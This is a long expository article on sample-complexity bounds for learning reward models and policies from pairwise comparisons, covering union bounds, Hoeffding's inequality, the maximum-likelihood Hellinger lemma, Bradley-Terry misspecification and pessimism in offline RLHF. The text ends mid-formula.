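# Finite-Class Sample-Complexity Bounds for Learning from Comparisons: Union Bounds, Log Cardinality and Confidence

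## Learning from comparisons and the union bound over a finite class

A sample-complexity bound gives a number of data points that is enough for a learning procedure to reach a chosen accuracy with a chosen probability. Researchers have proved many such bounds for learning from comparisons, the kind of data that a developer of language models collects by showing someone two responses to the same prompt and recording which one that person prefers. A good number of these bounds share one form. The learner picks from a finite class of candidates, and with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most a constant times

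√( log(|class|/δ) / n )

where n is the number of comparisons, |class| is the number of candidates, δ is a failure probability that the analyst sets in advance, and log is the natural logarithm. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, for example, prove a guarantee of this form for an algorithm that trains a language model directly on comparisons. Their class is the set of language models with one architecture and different weights.

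The expression follows from two elementary facts about probability. The first is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. The second is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

### Prompts, responses and rewards

A prompt x is the input to a language model, and a response a is the text the model returns. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|x) to each response to each prompt, so a language model is a policy. A reward model r is a function that gives a response to a prompt a score r(x, a), with higher scores for better responses. Developers often build a reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number (Swamy, Choudhury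 and colleagues, 2025, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*).

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the preferred one. In the standard setup, the prompt comes from a fixed distribution and both responses come from the reference policy, which is the model before any training on preferences. Comparisons are independent of one another.

Most of the theory also assumes something about how the labels arise. Under the Bradley-Terry model there is a true reward function r*, and the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b is

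exp(r*(x, a)) / ( exp(r*(x, a)) + exp(r*(x, b)) ).

The log-odds of preferring a over b equal the difference r*(x, a) − r*(x, b). If the two rewards are equal, the label is a coin flip. With a gap of one unit, the better response wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of three units, about 95%. Since only the difference matters, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so comparison data cannot reveal that constant. The labels are also noisy by construction, and at a gap of one unit about 27% of them contradict the true reward function.

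The assumption is strong. Swamy and colleagues adopt it for most of their analysis but call it unreasonable for labels pooled across many raters, which is how large datasets are made. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce that cycle, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

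Developers turn comparisons into a better policy in two main ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works in two stages. The first fits a reward model by maximum likelihood: from a reward class R, the learner picks the function under which the observed labels are most probable. The second trains the policy to earn a high average score from that reward model, minus a penalty of weight β on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty satisfies

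r(x, a) = β log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

and the last term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. A policy therefore implies a probability for every label, and DPO picks, from a policy class Π, the policy under which the observed labels are most probable.

### One reward model, fixed in advance

Swamy and colleagues point out that both fits are essentially classification problems, where the task is to predict which of two responses won. The simplest version drops the probabilities and counts mistakes. Let R be a finite list of reward models. The error L(r) of a reward model r is the probability that, on a fresh comparison, r fails to give the preferred response the higher score. Its empirical error L_n(r) is the share of the n comparisons in the data on which it fails. The learner computes L_n(r) for every r in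 R and selects the model r̂ with the lowest empirical error.

This procedure does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model. The raters' preferences may form cycles, and R may contain nothing close to a true reward function. We ask only how much worse r̂ is than the best member of R, the one the learner would pick with unlimited data.

Start with a single reward model r that someone wrote down before collecting any data. Each comparison contributes a 0 (r agreed with the label) or a 1 (it did not). These are n independent numbers between 0 and 1 with expected value L(r), and L_n(r) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for any t > 0,

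P( |L_n(r) − L(r)| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

With 3,000 comparisons, the probability that the empirical error is off by more than 2.5 percentage points is at most 4.7%. With 6,000, it is at most 0.11%. Doubling the data cuts the bound by a factor of more than forty because n appears in the exponent. All the logarithms that follow come from this exponential decay.

### A reward model chosen from the data

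Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to r̂, because it needs independence. As Sutherland (2025) explains in the lecture notes *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, the choice of r̂ depends on the whole dataset, so its mistakes on the first comparison and on the second are no longer independent.

The effect is large even in a toy case. Suppose 1,000 reward models assign scores at random, independently of one another and of the labels, so that each has a true error of exactly one half. On 100 comparisons, each model has a probability of about 0.0018 of agreeing with 65 or more of the labels, but the probability that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 0.83. A learner who picks the model that agrees with the most labels will therefore usually report an accuracy of 65% or better for a model that is no better than chance.

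Learning can fail completely when the set of candidates is unrestricted. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates overfitting with a predictor that memorizes its training data. The counterpart for comparisons is a reward model that gives a score of 1 to every response that won in the data and an arbitrary lower score to every other response. Its empirical error is zero as long as no response both won and lost, but it does no better than chance on prompts it has never seen.

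The way out is to ask for more than the accuracy of one empirical error. If L_n(r) is close to L(r) for every member of R at once, then it is close for r̂ too, however the learner arrived at r̂. This property is uniform convergence, and for a finite class the union bound delivers it. Say that a reward model misleads if its empirical error is off by more than t. Each member of R, taken alone, is fixed in advance, so it misleads with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²). There are |R| of them, and therefore

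P( at least one member of R misleads ) ≤ 2|R| exp(−2nt²).

The reward models share the same data, so their errors are dependent. The union bound still applies because it holds for any events.

What remains is to pass from accurate scores to a good choice. Set t = ε/2 and suppose no member misleads. Write r_best for the member of R with the lowest true error. Then

L(r̂) ≤ L_n(r̂) + ε/2 ≤ L_n(r_best) + ε/2 ≤ L(r_best) + ε.

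The first and last steps use the accuracy of the scores; the middle step holds because the learner chose the lowest empirical error. The selected model can lose ε/2 by looking better than it is and another ε/2 because the best one looks worse than it is. With t = ε/2 the failure probability is at most 2|R| exp(−nε²/2), and this is no greater than δ as soon as

n ≥ (2/ε²) · log(2|R|/δ).

Solving for ε instead gives √(2 log(2|R|/δ)/n), the expression from the beginning with its constants filled in. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state the result for any finite class and any loss between 0 and 1, so it is not specific to comparisons. Sutherland tightens the bound slightly by counting |R| + 1 bad events instead of 2|R|, since the argument needs every member of R not to look much better than it is, but only r_best not to look much worse.

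The guarantee is relative to the class. If every reward model in the class is poor, r̂ will be about as poor as the best of them. The guarantee also concerns ranking accuracy on pairs like those in the data. A policy trained hard to maximize r̂ may start producing responses that the reference policy almost never produces, and a reward model can be wrong about those with almost no effect on its ranking error.

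### What the logarithm costs

At ε = 0.05 the factor 2/ε² is 800, so the requirement is 800 · log(2|R|/δ).

| Reward models in the class | δ | ε | Comparisons that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8,478 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9,032 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 9,032 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 11,607 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 14,004 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 33,910 |

With 1,000 reward models and a 5% chance of failure, about 8,500 comparisons suffice. A class a thousand times as large needs about 14,000, less than twice as many. Class size and the failure probability δ enter only through the ratio |R|/δ, so doubling the class adds as many comparisons as halving δ does, 800 · log 2 or about 555. Halving ε has a larger effect, multiplying the required number of comparisons by four.

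Because log(2|R|/δ) = log|R| + log(2/δ), the 8,478 comparisons can be split into two parts. About 2,950 would be needed under Hoeffding's inequality to score a single reward model to within 2.5 points. The other 5,530 or so are needed because there are a thousand models to choose from, and their number is proportional to log|R|, the log cardinality of the class.

The union bound multiplies the failure probability by |R|, but the required n grows only with the logarithm of |R|. This is because Hoeffding's bound shrinks exponentially in n, so a modest increase in n offsets the factor of |R|. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, bounds the probability of a misleading estimate for one model by 1/(4nt²). The same argument then gives n ≥ |R|/(δε²), which is eight million for 1,000 models at δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05.

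The confidence level, 1 − δ, refers to the draw of the data, and δ caps the chance that the sample will be unrepresentative. If twenty teams each collected 8,478 comparisons and ran the procedure with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most one to select a reward model more than ε worse than the best. The bound does not limit how much worse that model could be. The share of prompts on which the reward model errs is described by L(r̂) and ε, not by δ. The required number of comparisons grows slowly as δ shrinks. Reducing the chance of failure from one in twenty to one in a thousand adds about 3,100 comparisons, and reducing it to one in a billion would bring the total to around 22,700.

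### Where the bound comes from

The requirement that a learner reach a small error with high probability goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which used one parameter h for both the error and the probability of failure. The learner had to reach an error of at most 1/h with probability at least 1 − 1/h. *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987) connected learning in this sense to finding a short hypothesis that fits the data. The same group's longer paper, *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer et al., 1989), proves the finite-class theorem in a few lines and credits it to the 1987 paper and to a 1982 book by Vladimir Vapnik.

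Their theorem is for labels without noise, and it is much stronger than the bound above. It assumes that some member of the class makes no mistakes and that the learner picks any member that fits the data perfectly. A candidate with true error above ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most exp(−εn). The union bound over the class gives |R| exp(−εn), which is at most δ when n ≥ (1/ε) log(|R|/δ). For 1,000 candidates at ε = δ = 0.05, 199 examples are enough, compared with 8,478 under the bound above.

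The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε when some candidate makes no mistakes, and as 1/ε² when even the best candidate makes some. In the first case, a single mistake rules a candidate out. In the second, if the best candidate disagrees with a quarter of the labels, the learner has to tell a 25% error from a 30% error, which takes many more observations. Comparisons fall in the second case because Bradley-Terry labels contradict the true reward function at a steady rate. Maximum likelihood recovers much of the faster 1/ε rate by using the assumed form of the noise.

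### Two classes at once

Some analyses need a statement about every pair of a policy and a reward model. Suppose a developer has a list Π of policies and a list R of reward models with scores between 0 and 1, and wants to estimate from n sampled prompts how each policy would fare under each reward model. For one policy and one reward model fixed in advance, the average score over the prompts is again an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. There are |Π||R| such averages. The union bound runs over all of them, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

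log(|Π||R|) = log|Π| + log|R|.

A thousand policies and a thousand reward models form a million pairs, which require 14,004 data points at ε = δ = 0.05, as the table shows. Including the reward models adds about 5,500 data points to what the policies alone would require.

Such statements come up in the analysis of RLHF because the learner picks the reward model from the data and then picks the policy to suit it, so neither is fixed in advance. An argument that covers all pairs covers the pair the learner picks. But the proof may not need a statement about all pairs. If one statement about all the reward models and a separate one about all the policies are enough, there are |Π| + |R| bad events, and 1,000 policies and 1,000 reward models require only 9,032 data points. If each reward model determines its own policy, at most |R| of the |Π||R| pairs can occur.

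### When counting overstates the cost

The union bound adds the probabilities of bad events as though no two could happen together. It is nearly exact when the events rarely overlap, but loose when members of the class resemble each other. Sutherland gives the extreme case of a model and a copy with one parameter changed by 0.00001. The two are right and wrong on practically the same comparisons, so the copy adds no new way to be misled. Yet copying all 1,000 reward models this way still raises the required number of comparisons by 555.

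Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured the effect of similarity between models using 66 ImageNet image classifiers. On average, two of these classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. With 50,000 test images, the plain union bound allowed 257,397 models to be scored with all scores accurate to within one percentage point with probability 95%. A refined bound that used the pairwise similarity allowed about four times as many. Under the further assumption that all models get a set of easy images right and make independent mistakes on the rest, the number rose to about 100 million.

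A factor of four in the number of models makes little difference to the amount of data needed. In the reward-model example, it adds 800 · log 4, or about 1,100 comparisons. In the analysis by Mania and colleagues, Hoeffding's inequality would add more slack than the union bound does. They computed the probabilities for a single model exactly, at the classifiers' average accuracy of 75.6%. With Hoeffding's inequality instead, the same union bound would allow only about 550 models. The inequality must also hold for a model that is right half the time, whose score fluctuates more, and it is not exact even for that model.

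For some classes, counting the rules gives a much looser bound than necessary. Blumer and colleagues consider rules that add up weighted answers to d yes-or-no questions and say yes when the total passes a threshold. The number of distinct rules lies between 2^(d(d−1)/2) and 2^(d²), so the log cardinality and the resulting bound grow like d². An argument based on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, gives a sample requirement that grows like d for fixed ε and δ. At d = 100, the log cardinality is at least 3,400, while the dimension is at most 101. The rules are so numerous because many of them differ on only a few inputs. Covering numbers handle these near-duplicates more systematically by counting clusters of similar functions instead of individual functions.

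### Fixing the class before seeing the data

The derivation assumes that R is fixed before the comparisons are collected. If the learner adds a reward model to R after looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to that model, and increasing |R| by one does not fix the problem. Otherwise, the bound would hold for a class containing only the memorizing reward model, with |R| = 1, even though that model's error on the sample does not reflect its error on new comparisons.

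This applies to a developer who trains a reward model, saves twenty checkpoints and wants to pick the best. If the developer scores the checkpoints on the training comparisons, the relevant class is every model that training could have produced, because the checkpoints' weights depend on those labels. Scoring them on held-out comparisons instead reduces the class to the twenty checkpoints, and about 5,300 such comparisons suffice at ε = δ = 0.05.

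That protection weakens if the developer reuses the same held-out data and lets each result guide the next attempt. For k models fixed in advance the error is of order √(log k/n), as Mania and colleagues note, but a simple adaptive strategy can push it to √(k/n). Suppose a developer scores 1,000 random reward models on 8,500 comparisons, reverses those that agree with fewer than half the labels, and lets all of them vote on each pair. Each model has a tiny accidental edge on these comparisons, and the vote combines these edges. The combined model agrees with roughly 61% of the labels in the data but only 50% of new ones. This 11-point error is possible because the combined model was not among the original 1,000, none of which is likely to be off by more than 2.5 points.

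The union bound can still handle this, but it requires more comparisons. The score of a model on n comparisons takes at most n + 1 different values, so an analyst who follows a fixed rule for reacting to scores can reach at most about (n + 1)^(k−1) different models in k rounds. The union bound applies to this set of models because it is fixed before the data are drawn. The logarithm of its size is (k − 1) log(n + 1), which grows linearly with k. For k = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 13 million comparisons.

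Reusing a test set seems to do less harm in practice than in this worst case. When other researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that the field had reused for almost a decade, all the models were less accurate on the new test sets, but those that had done better on the old ones still did better. Mania and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity between models, which leaves far fewer effectively different candidates than attempts.

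## Fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood over a finite class

Developers usually pick the reward model that gives the observed labels the highest probability, rather than the one that ranks the most pairs correctly. Most sample-complexity results for learning from comparisons rely on a single lemma about this choice. The lemma covers any finite class of conditional distributions p(y|x), which give the probability of an outcome y for an input x. For comparisons, x is a prompt and two responses, and y is the label.

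Huang and colleagues state the lemma as follows. Let F be a finite class of conditional distributions that contains the true one, p*. Draw n independent examples, and let p̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate from F. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(p̂) ≤ 2 log(|F|/δ) / n,

where D²(p) is the squared Hellinger distance between p(·|x) and p*(·|x), averaged over inputs x.

The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is the sum over outcomes y of (√p(y) − √q(y))². It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when no outcome is possible under both. The same difference in probability produces a larger distance near 0 and 1. If one model gives the first response a 50% chance of winning and another gives it 51%, their squared distance is 0.0001. For 98% and 99% it is 0.0017, because the second model gives the other response half the chance of winning that the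 first model does.

For a label with two values, the squared difference between the two win probabilities is at most the squared Hellinger distance, so the lemma also limits the error in the predicted probabilities. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and 8,478 comparisons, the right-hand side is 0.0023, so the root-mean-square error of the predicted probabilities is at most 4.8 percentage points.

### The proof

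Fix one candidate p before seeing any data. Take the logarithm of the ratio between its likelihood and that of the truth, halve it, and exponentiate:

W(p) = exp( ½ Σ log( p(yᵢ|xᵢ) / p*(yᵢ|xᵢ) ) ).

This is a product of n factors, each of the form √(p(y|x)/p*(y|x)). At a given input x, the expected value of one factor is Σ p*(y|x) · √(p(y|x)/p*(y|x)), which simplifies to Σ √(p(y|x) p*(y|x)). Multiplying out the squares in the definition of the Hellinger distance shows that this sum equals 1 minus half the squared distance at x. Averaging over inputs gives 1 − D²(p)/2, and since the examples are independent,

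E[W(p)] = (1 − D²(p)/2)ⁿ ≤ exp(−nD²(p)/2).

Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity reaches k times its expected value with probability at most 1/k. Setting k = |F|/δ gives

P( W(p) ≥ (|F|/δ) · exp(−nD²(p)/2) ) ≤ δ/|F|.

There are |F| candidates, so by the union bound the probability that any of them reaches its threshold is at most δ. Suppose none does. The class contains p*, and p̂ has the highest likelihood in the class, so its likelihood is at least that of the truth and W(p̂) ≥ 1. Hence

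1 < (|F|/δ) · exp(−nD²(p̂)/2),

and taking logarithms gives the lemma.

The argument needs the halving because Markov's inequality could not separate good candidates from bad ones using the likelihood ratio alone. The ratio's expected value is 1 for any candidate, good or bad, that puts no probability on outcomes that cannot occur. The expected square root of the ratio falls below 1 by an amount that depends on how far the candidate is from the truth.

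Training rarely finds the exact maximum, but the proof still works without it. If the average log-likelihood of p̂ is within η of the best in the class, then W(p̂) is at least exp(−nη/2) and the bound grows by η. *Polylogarithmic Sparsity of Randomly Reweighted NPMLEs for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) uses the same steps for a different statistical problem. It allows a candidate's total log-likelihood to be 2 below that of the truth, which raises the failure probability for that candidate by a factor of e.

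*FLAMBE* (2020), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, traces the version of this result for independent examples to a 2000 textbook by Sara van de Geer and remarks that machine learning had made too little use of it. The proof in *FLAMBE* allows each input to depend on earlier inputs and outcomes, as when a learner uses previous comparisons to choose the next one. Constants vary between papers; for example, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), on learning to imitate an expert, has 12 where Huang and colleagues have 2.

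### Why the squared error falls as 1/n

With noisy labels, the bound for counting mistakes shrinks only as 1/√n, while the lemma's bound shrinks as 1/n. Part of the difference is that the lemma bounds D², which is a squared error. The error in the predicted probabilities still shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

Analysing the likelihoods directly also gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality, which allows the same random error, about 1/√n over n comparisons, for every candidate, however close it is to the truth. A candidate at a small Hellinger distance D from the truth has an average log-likelihood about 2D² lower per comparison, and chance moves the gap between the two averages by about 2D/√n. This random variation shrinks as the candidate gets closer to the truth. The candidate can overtake the truth by chance only when 2D² is no larger than about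 2D/√n, that is, when D² is no larger than about 1/n.

The gain carries over to ranking accuracy when no pair is close to a toss-up. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by at least one unit of reward, so that the better one wins at least 73% of the time. To rank such a pair wrongly, the fitted model must misjudge the better response's win probability by at least 23 percentage points, so its ranking error exceeds that of the true reward function by at most 2D²/0.23. For 1,000 reward models and ε = δ = 0.05, about 3,430 comparisons are enough, against 8,478 when the learner counts mistakes. Halving ε doubles the number instead of quadrupling it. However, two responses from the same model are often about equally good, so few datasets will have this gap in every pair.

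Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, observed the effect of such gaps in a synthetic experiment. They trained small neural networks on comparisons generated from a known reward function, and on comparisons from a second function with the same rankings but evenly spaced scores, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. The networks ranked more pairs correctly when the scores were evenly spaced, especially when data were scarce.

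### Why the log loss needs no bound

Maximizing likelihood is the same as minimizing the log loss, −log p(y|x). This loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it. A candidate that gives a label a probability of one in a billion has a loss of about 21 when that label occurs, and a candidate that gives it probability zero has an infinite loss.

The proof does not need the loss to be bounded, because it only has to limit how often a wrong candidate p looks better than the truth. Markov's inequality gives this limit using only that the ratio W(p) is non-negative and has a small expected value. If p has a huge loss, W(p) moves toward zero and p is eliminated sooner. The truth may also fit an unlucky sample poorly, but the ratio accounts for this because both likelihoods come from the same data.

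Infinite classes are harder because the union bound has to run over a finite set of stand-ins, each with nearly the same log-likelihood as the functions it represents. Bracketing numbers count stand-ins of a suitable kind. *PASTA* (2025), which analyzes how to learn from customers' choices which set of products to offer, faces a related difficulty. Its proof needs bounded likelihood ratios, so it first mixes every candidate with a small amount of the true distribution.

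### From probabilities to rewards

The Bradley-Terry probability that a beats b is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid. A class of |R| reward functions therefore gives at most |R| conditional distributions, and the lemma applies with log(|R|/δ). The same holds for a policy class Π if each policy implies a reward function, as in DPO.

Training a policy requires accurate rewards as well as accurate probabilities, and the slope of the sigmoid determines how errors in one translate into errors in the other. A small error in a probability near 1 can correspond to a large error in the reward, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. Its slope is 0.25 when two responses have equal reward, 0.2 when their rewards differ by one unit, and 0.0066 when they differ by five. For larger gaps z, the slope shrinks roughly as exp(−z). Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 therefore raises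 the win probability from 50% to 73%, while increasing it from 5 to 6 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.8%.

Huang and colleagues assume that true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and they truncate the reward differences implied by a policy to between −2R_max and 2R_max. They then show that the mean squared error of those differences, over pairs of responses from the reference policy, is at most

128 · R_max² · exp(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

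with probability at least 1 − δ. Of this expression, 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n comes from the lemma, and the remaining 64 · R_max² · exp(4R_max) is the price of turning Hellinger distance into rewards.

The factor in front of log(|Π|/δ)/n is about 7,000 at R_max = 1 and 1.55 trillion at R_max = 5, which is 220 million times as large. The squared error can never exceed 9R_max², so the bound is informative only when it is below that value. For 1,000 policies at δ = 0.05, this takes more than 7,700 comparisons at R_max = 1 and 68 billion at R_max = 5. Huang and colleagues used 92,900 training comparisons in their experiment. Growing the class from a thousand policies to a million raises the number of comparisons needed by only 70%.

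Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence on R_max an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. Some exponential factor is unavoidable for pairs with large reward gaps. At a gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a few thousand labels will probably all favor the better response, just as they would at a gap of 15. But the specific exponent 4R_max comes from their proof, which converts Hellinger distance to a difference in probabilities before converting to rewards, and so loses the extra sensitivity of Hellinger distance near probabilities of 0 and 1.

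When every reward function in the class takes values between 0 and R_max, a direct conversion reduces the growth of the bound from exp(4R_max) to exp(R_max). If we write each win probability as sin²θ, with θ between 0 and π/2, the Hellinger distance between two label distributions is at least 0.9 times the difference between their angles. The reward gap changes at most 2/√s times as fast as the angle, where s is the slope of the sigmoid at R_max. Together, these bounds imply that the squared error in a reward difference is at most (π²/2) · (exp(R_max) + 2 + exp(−R_max)) times the squared Hellinger distance.

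The table gives the number of comparisons that suffice for a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in reward differences, at δ = 0.05.

| R_max | Members of the class | Bound of Huang and colleagues | Direct conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.9 million | 50,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 11.7 million | 84,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 million |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 million |

Even under the direct conversion, the range of the rewards affects the number of comparisons required more than the size of any class of reward models a developer could assemble. Going from R_max = 1 to R_max = 5 multiplies that number by about 30, as much as enlarging the class from a thousand members to 10¹²⁶. Policy guarantees that rely on this lemma also contain the exponential factor, although some algorithms that choose their comparisons during training avoid it.

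Bounds that do not use the number of functions in the class also depend on the same sigmoid slope. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. The mean squared error of their estimated reward differences is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, where d replaces the log cardinality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend this kind of result to nonlinear rewards and claim a bound without restrictions on the complexity of the class. They still assume that some setting of the parameters gives the true reward function, and their bound still depends on the number of parameters d and divides by the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the data and the allowed parameters.

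### Only differences for the same prompt

All of these bounds concern differences between rewards, since comparisons cannot determine a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards. If a fitted model gives one response a score of 3 and a response to another prompt a score of 1, the comparison data are no evidence that the first prompt received the better answer. Zhu and colleagues remove part of the ambiguity by requiring the parameters to sum to zero. The constant does not affect the choice among responses to a single prompt.

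Comparisons can also fail to determine reward differences between responses to the same prompt. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never a member of one pair with a member of the other, the labels alone don't determine the gap between the two pairs. The structure of the reward class may then determine it, but not necessarily correctly. Pukdee and colleagues measure the problem with a connectivity degree. For any two reward functions in the class, they divide the disagreement on the pairs in the data by the disagreement on the responses of interest, and the connectivity degree is the smallest such ratio. A low value means that two functions can disagree much less on the data than on the responses of interest.

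They also computed this quantity for real datasets. Using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, they trained reward models on top of a frozen Llama language model and tested them on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. A model trained on SHP ranked 78.4% of test pairs correctly and one trained on HH-RLHF 74.0%, although the SHP model had smaller reward gaps. SHP's connectivity to the test distribution was more than four times that of HH-RLHF. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2%.

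### When the class does not contain the truth

The proof uses realizability in one place, where it says that the likelihood of p̂ is at least that of the truth. If p* is not in F, the likelihood of p̂ is only sure to match that of the best candidate available, and the truth may have a higher one. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) works out the cost. For a finite class its bound is

D²(p̂) ≤ 6 log(2|F|/δ)/n + 2 log(1 + χ²),

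where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the truth from the closest member of the class: the sum over outcomes of (p*(y) − p(y))²/p(y), averaged over inputs. The second term does not shrink as n grows. Suppose the better response wins 75% of the time in every pair and the closest candidate says 70%. The second term is then 0.024, and with 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05 the first term drops below it after about 2,700 comparisons. Here the lack of a bound on the log loss does matter. If every candidate gives probability zero to some label that can occur, χ² is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

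A larger class can shrink this term, unless the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In that case, no reward function reproduces the true preference probabilities. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a reward function can reproduce them if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of responses. Preferences can violate this condition without being circular. Suppose raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 95% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. The ranking A, B, C agrees with all three majorities. But under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for the first two pairs (0.2 and 2.9) add up, so A should beat C about 96% of the time, not 60%.

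Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases the expected log loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence of the fitted preference probabilities from the true ones. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. With unlimited data and an unrestricted class of reward functions, maximum likelihood therefore converges to the Bradley-Terry model that minimizes this average divergence.

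The closest model can rank responses in the wrong order. In the example, if all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives B a 59% chance of beating A, although raters prefer A, because B's overwhelming record against C raises its score. The ranking B, A, C disagrees with a third of the labels, while A, B, C would disagree with 30%. Given enough data, a learner that minimized disagreements with the labels would choose the better ranking, because that method does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. The outcome also depends on how often the developer collects each pair. If A and B meet more than three and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, even with the raters' preferences unchanged.

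*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a similar reversal with four responses split into two groups. The log-odds between the groups favor the first, but the best-fitting reward function gives that group the lower average reward.

More data cannot remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues generated labels from a Bradley-Terry model with 16 possible responses, then from a distorted version that no reward function can reproduce. The distortion kept the original as the closest Bradley-Terry model. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original model and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the distorted one. The learned rewards approached the same target in both cases.

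How often real data violate the assumption depends on how developers collect them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model holds whenever, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate distributions. A developer who generates good and bad responses with two different models satisfies this condition by design, but one who edits the losing response to create the winning one probably does not. Pooling raters also causes problems. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the types of rater behind a pooled dataset, and that identifying them takes rankings of three or more responses.

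The lemma holds for any finite class of preference distributions that contains the true one, including distributions with cyclic preferences. Without a reward function, however, the learner has predicted win probabilities but no scores to maximize.

A perfect fit also does not guarantee that the recovered reward is the one a developer wants. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models raters who weigh the merits of two responses only as far as their attention allows and otherwise fall back on habits, such as a liking for concise answers or familiar formats. Choices shaped by such habits can pass the cycle test. The Bradley-Terry model then represents them exactly, the class can contain the reward that generated them, and the error falls as 1/n, but the learned reward ranks some pairs opposite to how the raters would on reflection.

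## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Developers fit a reward function to train a policy, but a good fit does not guarantee a good policy. Let J(π) be the average true reward of policy π's responses. The regret of a learned policy π̂ against a comparator π* is J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* can be any policy the developer wants to match. The likelihood bound covers only pairs of responses from the reference policy, while training pushes the learned policy toward responses that the fitted function scores too highly. This causes overoptimization, in which the score from the fitted function keeps rising while the true reward falls.

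The coverage coefficient measures how much an error can grow between the reference policy and another policy π:

C(π) = the average of π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) over the responses that π gives.

The reference policy has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability 1/2 has a coefficient of 2, and one that always gives a response with reference probability 1/10,000 has a coefficient of 10,000. The coefficient compounds over long responses. If it is 1.05 for each token, regardless of the preceding tokens, a 200-token response has a coefficient of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

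Guarantees assume either all-policy or single-policy coverage. An all-policy bound contains the largest C(π) in the class, so one badly covered policy is enough to make the bound large. If the bound contains only the comparator's coefficient, as it does under single-policy coverage, then given enough comparisons the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

### Pessimism

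Pessimism is the usual way to get a guarantee that requires only single-policy coverage. The learner scores each policy by its value under the least favorable reward function that the data have not ruled out, then picks the policy with the highest score. A policy that relies on responses that are rare in the data scores badly, because some reward function consistent with the data gives those responses low reward.

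Zhu and colleagues did this for their weighted sums of features, considering all weightings within a certain distance of the maximum likelihood estimate. They construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n > 1. The pessimistic policy's regret on the same problem falls as 1/√n. A lower bound shows that no method can improve on its general rate by more than a constant factor.

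Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to general reward classes. Their method keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood comes within a set margin of the maximum. For a finite class, the regret is then at most a constant times

C_r · κ · √( log(|R|/δ) / n ),

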